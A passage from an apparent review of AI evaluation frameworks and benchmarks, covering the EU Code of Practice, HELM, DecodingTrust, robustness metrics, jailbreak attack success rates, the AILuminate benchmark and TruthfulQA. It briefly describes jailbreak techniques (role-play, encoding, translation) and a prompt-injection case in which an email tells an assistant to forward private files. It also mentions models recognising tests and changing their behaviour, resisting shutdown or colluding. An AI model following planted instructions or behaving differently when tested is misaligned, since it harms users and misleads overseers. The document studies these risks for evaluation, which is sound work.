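The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much closer to an official account of what developers should test. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission (2025), developers of models with systemic risk can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with their duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign, because signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways.

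That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to models with systemic risk and not to AI systems. It treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle instead of a single check before release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that signatories must always consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
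- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Signatories have to write scenarios of how each risk they identify could cause harm, then analyse the risk with model evaluations and other evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the Code also requires signatories to test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods that bring out the most a model can do. They might fine-tune the model, give it tools or let it compute for longer. The effort must match what a realistic attacker could manage and how people will use the model, and it must reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. In a standard benchmark run, by contrast, a poor result may only mean that the tester did too little to bring out the model's abilities.

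Signatories also need independent external evaluators. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator and one for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence for similarity. Because benchmarks can help a developer avoid outside testing, it is important to know how much of the Code's subject matter they cover.

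### How well existing benchmarks cover the Code

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) tries to answer this by counting benchmark questions. The Code names 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine propensities, which are tendencies such as hallucination or discriminatory bias. The researchers took all 194,955 questions from six benchmarks that developers often cite in their public reports: MMLU, BBQ, CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA. They recorded which capabilities and propensities each question tested.

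Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, each of which could have more than one label. The researchers compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
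| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

The coverage is narrower than the large numbers of questions suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where the judge treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although the model may not have known the answer. About 96% of the bias questions come from BBQ, so "bias" here mostly means bias involving BBQ's American social categories.

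The researchers also added up their counts for each of the Code's four risks, judging for themselves which capabilities and propensities contribute to each. Coverage was about 88% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The manipulation figure is misleading because it includes every question about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

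The judge also labelled about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic problems, as tests of a "tendency to deploy harmfully". The researchers take this as evidence that the exam is forward-looking, but it seems more likely that the judge misapplied the label. The validation also provides little evidence about whether the judge missed questions in the rarest categories. Its sample came from the same six benchmarks, so it probably contained few or no questions about autonomy or evading oversight.

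Even so, the zeros are believable. These benchmarks consist of written questions with fixed answers. To test whether a model would hide its actions from a supervisor, a tester has to give it a task to carry out under supervision, which is why the researchers recommend interactive tests.

*Bench-2-CoP* does not show that these dangers go untested, because it leaves out specialised and often confidential evaluations, such as those by METR and Apollo Research. The Future of Life Institute also cites published results from cyber and CBRN evaluations. Counting questions is a crude measure too, since a single realistic hacking exercise may reveal more than thousands of multiple-choice questions. It is safer to conclude only that the benchmarks developers most often publish provide very little evidence about three of the Code's four main risks. COMPL-AI's original suite would not have filled the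 gap, because its cyberattack tests measure whether a model can resist an attack rather than carry one out.

### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, although models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

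The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15, do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was in force by late July 2026. It moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, a delay of 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products covered by Annex I (Data Governance Signal, *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*).

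The amendment changed the Act's dates more than its duties. Mills notes that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight remain the same. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for this reason, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives Brussels more time. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. COMPL-AI's 74 questions are based on this duty, though a developer could also meet it with a clear notice on the screen.

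The extra time matters for testing because the Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the duties it covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of the first one for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October 2026. That standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, so it does not define what level of robustness is "appropriate" for a model.

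Whoever writes the standards on robustness and accuracy will have considerable influence over that answer. The process for developing the AI standards is not very open, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

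## What other baseline lists include and leave out

The AI Verify Foundation and the COMPL-AI researchers started with principles and then looked for tests. Other groups started with research topics, known weaknesses or existing guidance. Their lists overlap with Singapore's five attributes, but none has the same five.

### HELM and its rule for what to measure

Stanford University's HELM, a test suite from 2022, has the clearest rule for choosing attributes. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, went through the topics of AI conferences and collected 32 properties that people want from AI systems. They kept only those that a tester can measure on any model by sending it inputs and observing what comes back. This ruled out 25 properties, because a tester would also need one of the following:

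- knowledge of how developers built the model (privacy, environmental impact)
- a model with a particular structure (explainability)
- access to the model's internal workings (interpretability)
- knowledge of the wider system (security, reliability, transparency)
- knowledge of the social context (accountability, oversight, accessibility)

The seven that passed were accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so it is right about 700 times out of 1,000 when it is 70% confident. HELM separates fairness, which concerns differences in accuracy between social groups, from bias, which concerns the model's choice of words, such as how often it mentions women. Singapore put both under bias.

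HELM's rule favors attributes that can be measured, as Singapore's two questions did, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and publish what they rejected. Readers can see that they left out oversight and security because testers lacked information, not because anybody thought them unimportant. They left out privacy because a tester would have to know how the developer built the model. Singapore had the same problem a year later with its data governance tests.

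The Stanford team made some exceptions. It reported training efficiency and environmental impact where developers had published figures, and added separate tests for memorised copyrighted text and for disinformation.

HELM also differs from Singapore's baseline by applying several metrics to the same tasks, whereas Singapore recommends separate benchmarks for each attribute. Liang and colleagues ran up to seven metrics on each of 16 core tasks, covering 98 of the 112 possible combinations. This can expose a model's weaknesses on the tasks where they matter. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-best accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%. With small changes to the input, such as typos, its accuracy fell to 38.9%.

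HELM also shows why a common list is useful. Before the project, developers and researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and some prominent models had no task in common. HELM raised the average to 96% for 30 models, all tested under the same conditions.

### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

*DecodingTrust* (2023) concentrates on how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail, since people were already proposing to use such models in healthcare and finance. It has eight perspectives:

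- toxicity
- stereotype bias
- robustness to inputs written to mislead the model
- robustness to unfamiliar inputs
- robustness to misleading examples in the prompt
- privacy
- machine ethics
- fairness

DecodingTrust found that the models it tested could easily be misled into producing toxic and biased text, and into leaking private information from both the training data and the conversation. Three of its eight perspectives are kinds of robustness, and none is factual accuracy. Singapore borrowed most of its safety taxonomy from this suite, so it had to take factuality from another source.

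TrustLLM, from 2024, does include truthfulness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshops on trustworthy language technology, lists TrustLLM's eight principles as truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. The TrustLLM team built tests for the first six, using more than 30 datasets and 16 models, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024). The team did not build tests for transparency or accountability.

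The same review reports that models that did well on ordinary language tasks also tended to score higher on trustworthiness. This may be because better models really are more trustworthy, but the trustworthiness tests could also partly measure general ability.

These three suites are now mostly of historical interest, and the models they ranked are obsolete. Stanford followed HELM with separate suites for safety (2024) and capabilities (2025). In 2025, members of the DecodingTrust team released MMDT, and members of the TrustLLM team released TrustGen. Both also test models that work with images.

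### NIST and Japan

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These are closer to governance principles than to attributes. The framework covers every kind of AI system and prescribes no particular tests. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists 12 narrower risks, including invented information, harmful bias and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

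Japan's list is more specific. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) takes six principles from the government's guidelines for business: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy protection, security and transparency. The institute left out accountability because it thinks organisations achieve it by checking their work on the other six, assigning responsibility and disclosing information. It then searched American, British and Singaporean publications for items related to at least one of the six, and arrived at ten "evaluation perspectives":

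- control of toxic output
- prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy protection
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Japan's guide is mainly for products built on language models, which largely explains why it is broader. Under security, for instance, it includes resistance to prompt injection, which Singapore had left for future work. But the guide is less precise, because it gives example questions where Singapore names benchmarks. One question is whether there are any problems with the system's toxicity score, but the institute gives no figure that would count as a problem.

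In July 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute updated its *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, available in Japanese. The update keeps the ten perspectives and adds two for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions on their own.

### Where the lists agree

The table compares the lists with Singapore's. "Yes" means that a list includes the attribute, although NIST provides no test for any of them.

| Attribute | Singapore | HELM | DecodingTrust | TrustLLM | NIST | Japan |
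|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias or unfair treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under safety | No | Yes |
| Privacy or memorised data | Yes | Extra test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine ethics | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
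| Transparency or explainability | No | No | No | Named, no test | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No | No | No | Named, no test | Yes | No |
| Calibration | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Efficiency | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | Frontier models only | No | No | No | Only in the 2024 profile | Partly |

Only robustness and bias appear in all six lists, though Singapore's other three attributes appear in nearly all of them. This overlap supports Singapore's choice less than it seems to, because the lists are not independent. Singapore drew on HELM and DecodingTrust, and Japan drew on NIST and Singapore.

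Security and explainability appear mainly in the lists for organisations, which can inspect their own systems and records. Researchers who could only send prompts to a model mostly left both out. A company that takes its baseline from a research suite will therefore measure only what an outsider can test, even though it could check much more.

### One test, several principles

The lists also put the same attribute under different principles. TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, is Singapore's test of factuality, which it places under robustness. Guldimann and colleagues use the same benchmark in COMPL-AI as a test of capabilities, which they place under transparency. Factuality is not an isolated case:

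| Attribute | Singapore, 2023 | COMPL-AI, 2024 | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Robustness | Transparency | Human-centric, safety, transparency |
| Toxicity | Fairness | Social and environmental well-being | Human-centric, safety, fairness |
| Robustness | Robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Safety, transparency |
| Bias | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centric, fairness, transparency |
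| Leaked personal data | Data governance | Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection |

This matters when someone reports a score for a principle. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on tests with altered inputs and 0.5 on TruthfulQA, and an evaluator averages the results under each principle. The same answers give the model 0.7 for robustness under Singapore's mapping and 0.9 under COMPL-AI's, where the 0.5 lowers its transparency score instead.

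A change in the mapping can also be mistaken for a change in the model. When the AI Verify Foundation revised its framework in 2025, it put tests for hallucination under safety. A company that averaged its test results for each principle before and after the revision could report better robustness without having improved its model.

Japan links six of its ten perspectives to more than one principle. This is more accurate than assigning each perspective to a single principle, since toxic text can be both unsafe and unfair. The links work well for a checklist, but anyone who used them to average scores for each principle would count one bad toxicity result against three principles.

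HELM gets several kinds of score from the same questions. It runs TruthfulQA in its original form to measure accuracy, with typos and similar changes to measure robustness, and with changes to dialect or to words for race and gender to measure fairness. HELM can therefore report a fairness score on TruthfulQA, which would make little sense in Singapore's baseline. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across HELM's tasks. This is unsurprising, because the robustness and fairness scores are themselves accuracy scores, taken from the worst result among several versions of a question, so good results on all three are not independent pieces of evidence.

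Anyone reporting such results should therefore give the attribute, benchmark and score first, then say which framework's mapping they used. "0.5 on TruthfulQA, which Singapore's 2023 baseline places under robustness" is clumsy, but readers can compare it with results from other frameworks, which they can't do with "0.7 for robustness".

### Should every model face tests for dangerous capabilities?

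The largest disagreement is about tests for extreme risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons and the loss of human control over a model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations check whether a model could do serious harm, for example through hacking or skilled manipulation. Alignment evaluations check whether it is inclined to use its capabilities to do such harm.

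Singapore adopted both categories. It also adopted the view that only frontier models need these tests, which the AI Verify Foundation attributes to Shevlane and colleagues. The foundation doesn't argue for this limit, but there are good reasons for it. If the most capable models cannot help somebody build a weapon, weaker ones probably can't either, so testing them all would waste scarce expert time. There were also few tests to run in 2023. The foundation found none for long-term planning, political strategy or building new AI systems, nor for any of the alignment risks it listed, such as resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems.

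The main problem with this position is that a model can stop being a frontier model without becoming less dangerous. The foundation uses an industry definition under which frontier models "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes a model once a competitor catches up with it. But if the model could help an amateur make a pathogen when it was released, it can still do so when ten newer models are better. As the frontier advances, more models behind it will pass any fixed level of danger.

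General capability is also an imperfect guide to specific dangers. A modest model trained extensively on biology or hacking could outperform a stronger general model in that field. Someone who downloads a model can also train it further and connect it to tools, which may give it abilities its developer never tested.

Testing widely also helps in interpreting baseline scores. Singapore's catalogue lists situational awareness as a dangerous capability, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. If a model can do this, its good scores for toxicity or bias may not predict how it will behave with real users.

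The foundation's position is less restrictive than "frontier models only" suggests, because it asks every organisation developing a model to find out whether the model might pose such risks. That seems to require at least some testing. A cheap first check might be to compare the model's general and specialist benchmark scores with those of a model that experts have already thoroughly examined. Only models whose scores suggested they were close to a known danger would then need the expensive tests.

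Part of the dispute also comes from confusing tests of whether a system refuses dangerous requests with tests of what its model can do. In Japan's guide, the perspective on toxic output includes a check that the system withholds information useful for cyberattacks, terrorism or CBRN weapons. This check applies to any language model product, whether or not its model is at the frontier. It doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal, so a highly dangerous model with good safeguards would pass. A harmless model might fail if it offered useless instructions.

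Every baseline should include refusal tests, because they take little effort and can start with a list of prompts. Full capability tests need specialists and much more effort, so it makes sense to reserve them for some models. A model should qualify for them by reaching a fixed level of capability, general or specialist, rather than by its rank among competitors. Somebody has to set that level, which is difficult because the tests needed to do so are still developing.

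### What governments ask for in 2026

Official practice in 2026 still mostly limits capability tests to the strongest models. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, includes them only for models with systemic risk.

The United States has a narrower, voluntary framework for testing the offensive cyber capabilities of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that an executive order of 2 June called for the framework and that the White House completed it by the deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies. The administration announced it on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. With only that information, outsiders could not compare the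 tests with any other list or know what result would count as dangerous.

Japan's July 2026 revision approaches loss of control differently. The Japan AI Safety Institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications on AI agents, and extended the guide's scope from effects on users to effects on the networks, databases and outside services that an agent can reach. One of the two new perspectives covers autonomous behaviour, including whether operators can observe and control risky actions such as deleting files or gaining extra access rights. The other covers interaction with the outside world, including whether an agent sends harmful requests or leaks confidential information.

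These questions apply to any agent built on a language model, because even a mediocre model can do damage if a company gives it permission to delete files. They also complement the American tests. A cyber capability test can show that a model is able to break into a company's systems, and Japan's questions cover whether the operator would notice and could stop it.

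## Measuring robustness

Robustness is one of only two attributes on all six lists, but the word covers at least three properties: stability under harmless changes of wording, performance on unfamiliar inputs, and resistance to deliberate attack. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

| Property | Input | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability under harmless changes | Ordinary questions, plus versions with typos or different wording | Ask every version and mark the answers | Average accuracy, or the lowest mark for each question |
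| Performance on unfamiliar inputs | Questions unlike the training data in style, subject or date | Run the model on a familiar and an unfamiliar set | Accuracy on the unfamiliar set, or the drop from the familiar one |
| Resistance to attack | Text designed to cause a mistake or draw out a forbidden answer | Send the attacks, once or many times, and grade the replies | Accuracy under attack, or the share of attacks that succeed |

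### Harmless changes and the worst-case score

For HELM, Liang and colleagues used perturbations, small changes to the input such as misspellings or different capital letters, that should not affect the answer. They limited this test to tasks with a definite answer, such as classification, because nobody can easily specify how a long piece of writing should change when the prompt contains a typo. Their score is:

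Robustness = (1/n) × Σᵢ minⱼ m(model(Tⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a question, Tⱼ(xᵢ) is one version of it, yᵢ is the correct answer, and m is the mark, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The evaluator takes the lowest mark over all versions of each question, then averages these lowest marks over the n questions. The original wording counts as one version, so a model's robustness cannot exceed its accuracy.

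Suppose a model answers three questions, each in its original form and two rewordings:

| Question | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| All | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | **0.78** | **0.33** |

The model gets seven of the nine answers right, so its plain average is 0.78, but its worst-case score is 0.33. COMPL-AI's method for altered questions would give it the maximum score of 1, because the model's accuracy is higher on the rewordings (0.83) than on the originals (0.67) and COMPL-AI caps the ratio of the two at 1.

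The worst-case score is the most useful of the three for someone who has to rely on every answer, but it depends heavily on the number of versions. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right would score 0.73 with three versions and 0.35 with ten. Real mistakes tend to cluster on hard questions, so the score would probably fall less steeply. Two worst-case scores are still comparable only if the evaluators made the same changes. Some failures may also be random variation that would appear if the evaluator repeated the same wording.

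The test is valid only if the change is harmless. One wrong letter can turn the name of a medicine into the name of another, and a model that then changes its answer is behaving correctly.

A model's answers can also be stable because it ignores changes that matter. According to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that models could keep performing well when their instructions were nonsensical. To test for this, HELM includes contrast sets, in which inputs are edited so that the correct answer changes. COMPL-AI later used the same kind of test. People have to write these edits, and HELM had them for only two of its tasks.

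### Sensitivity to the format of the prompt

The layout of a test can also affect results more than the choice of model. FormatSpread, a 2024 method by Sclar and colleagues, varies only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. These variations changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar results for wording. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Another study ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. A developer could therefore move up a ranking by picking a favourable prompt. Reporting the range of scores over several prompts would make this harder to hide.

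More recent work mostly finds less sensitivity in larger models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell as models grew within the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families, and that nearly all chat models were less sensitive than their base models. Including one worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 across four formats. GPT-4 was less sensitive but still affected, and no format was best for everything.

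Some evidence goes against a simple trend, though. In tests with images, *Promptception* (2025) found GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro more sensitive than medium-sized open models. The researchers attribute this to the two closed models being trained to follow instructions strictly, which made them respond more to small differences between instructions. If they are right, better instruction-following could increase this sensitivity.

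*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how rewording a prompt affects a model's output. It treats the model as a function of its prompt and uses the function's slope to approximate the effect of a rewording. Under this approximation, the log probability of the next word changes by at most the size of the slope multiplied by the distance between the two prompts. Two prompts that mean the same to a person can still be far apart for the model. Liu and Chu also found that the template around a question typically influenced the model's raw scores for the next word more than the question did.

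All the models named here are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so these figures are weak evidence of how sensitive the best current models are. Evaluators should measure the effect in each new model instead of assuming that it has gone away.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution if it differs greatly from the model's training data. The tests in *DecodingTrust*, which Singapore recommends for robustness, include film reviews rewritten in the style of Shakespeare and questions about events after the model's training data ended. The best answer to such a question may be that the model doesn't know, so this test is close to a test of factuality.

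Results from 2023 were mixed. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) cites work in which both chatbots did well on multiple-choice questions but struggled with unfamiliar ones. Some samples were very small. One test in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) had 100 medical cases and 50 possible diagnoses, an average of two cases per diagnosis. With 100 cases, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

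The larger difficulty is knowing which questions are unfamiliar to a model. Liang and colleagues left performance on unfamiliar inputs out of HELM partly because testing it requires information about the training data. Training data drawn from much of the public internet probably includes plenty of imitation Shakespeare, for example. Unfamiliar questions may also be harder, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused it. Questions about recent events are the safest choice, but only until the next model's training data includes those events. If an application can search the web, these questions mainly test its search.

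### Attacks that cause mistakes

A typo can appear in a test of harmless changes, where the tester picks typos that people commonly make, or in a test of attacks, where an attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail. HELM left out such attacks because the search takes many queries to each model, each depending on earlier replies.

DecodingTrust avoided some of this work by reusing attacks. It started with AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks with misleading changes such as typos and distracting sentences. For a harder version, AdvGLUE++, it searched for word changes that fooled three other models, including the open model Alpaca, then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same texts.

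| Model (2023) | Accuracy on texts built against Alpaca | Drop from ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.64% | 31.97 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.23% | 29.91 points |

GPT-4 was more accurate under attack, but it also lost slightly more accuracy because it had started higher. Which model was more robust therefore depends on whether the evaluator reports accuracy under attack or the drop in accuracy, and the same choice arises with any new model. The scores probably overstated robustness, since someone attacking GPT-4 directly could have searched for its particular weaknesses.

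### Attack success rates

Other attacks are meant to produce a forbidden answer instead of a wrong one. A jailbreak is an input a user writes to try to get past a model's safety restrictions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of these rates are "apples-to-oranges" and do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer.

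Attack success rates can be hard to compare partly because they cover different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the rate for help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and each had probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 50 attempts, this gives 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks may never work and attackers learn from failures, but a rate for one attempt still can't be compared with a rate for 50.

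The judge that grades the answers can matter just as much. *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of five candidate judges on 921 items with known correct labels. The last column below shows the percentage of a model's answers each judge would report as unsafe if 20% truly were and the judge made mistakes at the same rates as in that trial.

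| Judge | Unsafe answers marked safe | Safe answers marked unsafe | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

The same answers could produce a success rate of 4% or 78%, depending on the judge. Judge 4 comes closest to the true rate in this example, but only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Goel and colleagues chose the first judge because they considered missed unsafe answers worse than false alarms. They accept that it is not accurate enough for a finished benchmark.

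A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that addresses this by combining refusals of harmful requests, including under attack, with answers to harmless ones.

Evaluators can also measure how much an attack costs. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attack under the same conditions. Policymakers can interpret a price more easily than a percentage, but the price could drop suddenly if somebody publishes a new attack.

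None of these measures shows how much harm a successful attack allows. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and their ease of use. Under this proposal, one jailbreak that works on every dangerous topic would count for more than ten that each unlock a rude joke.

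### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

Goel and colleagues built their benchmark for MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. Version 0.5, from October 2025, compares a model's safety with and without attacks:

1. The tester sends the model 1,200 prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm.
2. A judge labels each answer as violating or not violating the safety rules.
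3. Software turns every prompt into several attacks, using techniques such as role-play, misdirection, encoding and translation.
4. The same judge labels the new answers.
5. The tester subtracts the share of safe answers under attack from the original share. The difference is called the Resilience Gap.

Under attack, the average share of safe answers across 39 text models fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Thirty-five models received a lower grade, and six of them dropped by two grades. The share of safe answers fell least for sexual content, where it had been lowest before the attacks. MLCommons tested only models with downloadable weights and did not name them, so the results cannot help anyone choose between products.

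Using one judge for both scores makes them comparable only if the judge is equally accurate on both sets of answers, and it probably wasn't. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers would give a rate of about 30% even for a perfectly safe model, yet the reported average without attacks was only 20%. Goel and colleagues measured the error rate on attack prompts, so the judge may have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers to ordinary prompts. Part of the gap between the two scores could therefore come from the judge.

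The average also depends on the choice of attacks. Two techniques had a large effect and another had almost none, but the average weights all attacks equally. Adding weak attacks would therefore make every model look more resilient, even though a real attacker would use the strongest. Goel and colleagues say the benchmark does not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The grades need similar care because they are relative to a reference model. Under the grading in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can give up to 23.1% unsafe answers and still be graded "Good". No model earned a grade above "Good" under attack.

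In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) released version 0.7, which focuses on method. It starts from a taxonomy of single-message attacks, so that testers can justify and reproduce their choice of attacks. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* had set out plans for a version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge and named results. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA are partners in the project and are helping develop a Chinese-language version.

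### Instructions hidden in documents

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Prompt injection is broader because it also includes instructions in outside material, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The user may then be the victim. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains instructions to forward private files.

AILuminate's jailbreak scores do not cover hidden instructions, because the benchmark is deliberately limited to attacks by users. A test for hidden instructions needs a harmless request, a document with planted instructions and an application that can act on them. The attack succeeds if the application follows the planted instructions. The resulting action need not be toxic or illegal. It could be forwarding a file, which is ordinary behaviour when the user has asked for it, so a judge trained to spot harmful answers could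 miss the attack.

The tester should also record whether the application completed the user's request, because an application that ignored every document would resist all the instructions hidden in them but be useless. The result depends on both the model and the application's permissions.

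## Measuring factuality

Factuality, which Singapore placed under robustness, combines three properties that need different tests: whether an answer agrees with the world, whether it agrees with a document the user has supplied, and whether the model declines to answer when it would otherwise be guessing. If a company handbook gives the wrong refund period, a chatbot that repeats it is faithful to its source but misinforms the customer. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers the first two properties by defining hallucination as incorrect or fabricated output "with respect to universal facts or specific sources".

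### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the test in Singapore's baseline, contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied, "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

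The largest models Lin and colleagues tested were generally the least truthful. The researchers expected this, because a model that learns to imitate human writing will also imitate mistakes that people often write down, and larger models are better imitators. To check that strange wording wasn't the cause, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and the larger models then did better.

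TruthfulQA wrote its questions in two rounds. In the first, it tried each question on GPT-3 and discarded those the model consistently got right, which left 437. It then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them.

Human raters scored the answers for truthfulness and, separately, for whether they were informative. An answer counts as truthful if it contains no false claims, so a model that always said "No comment" would get a perfect truthfulness score. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

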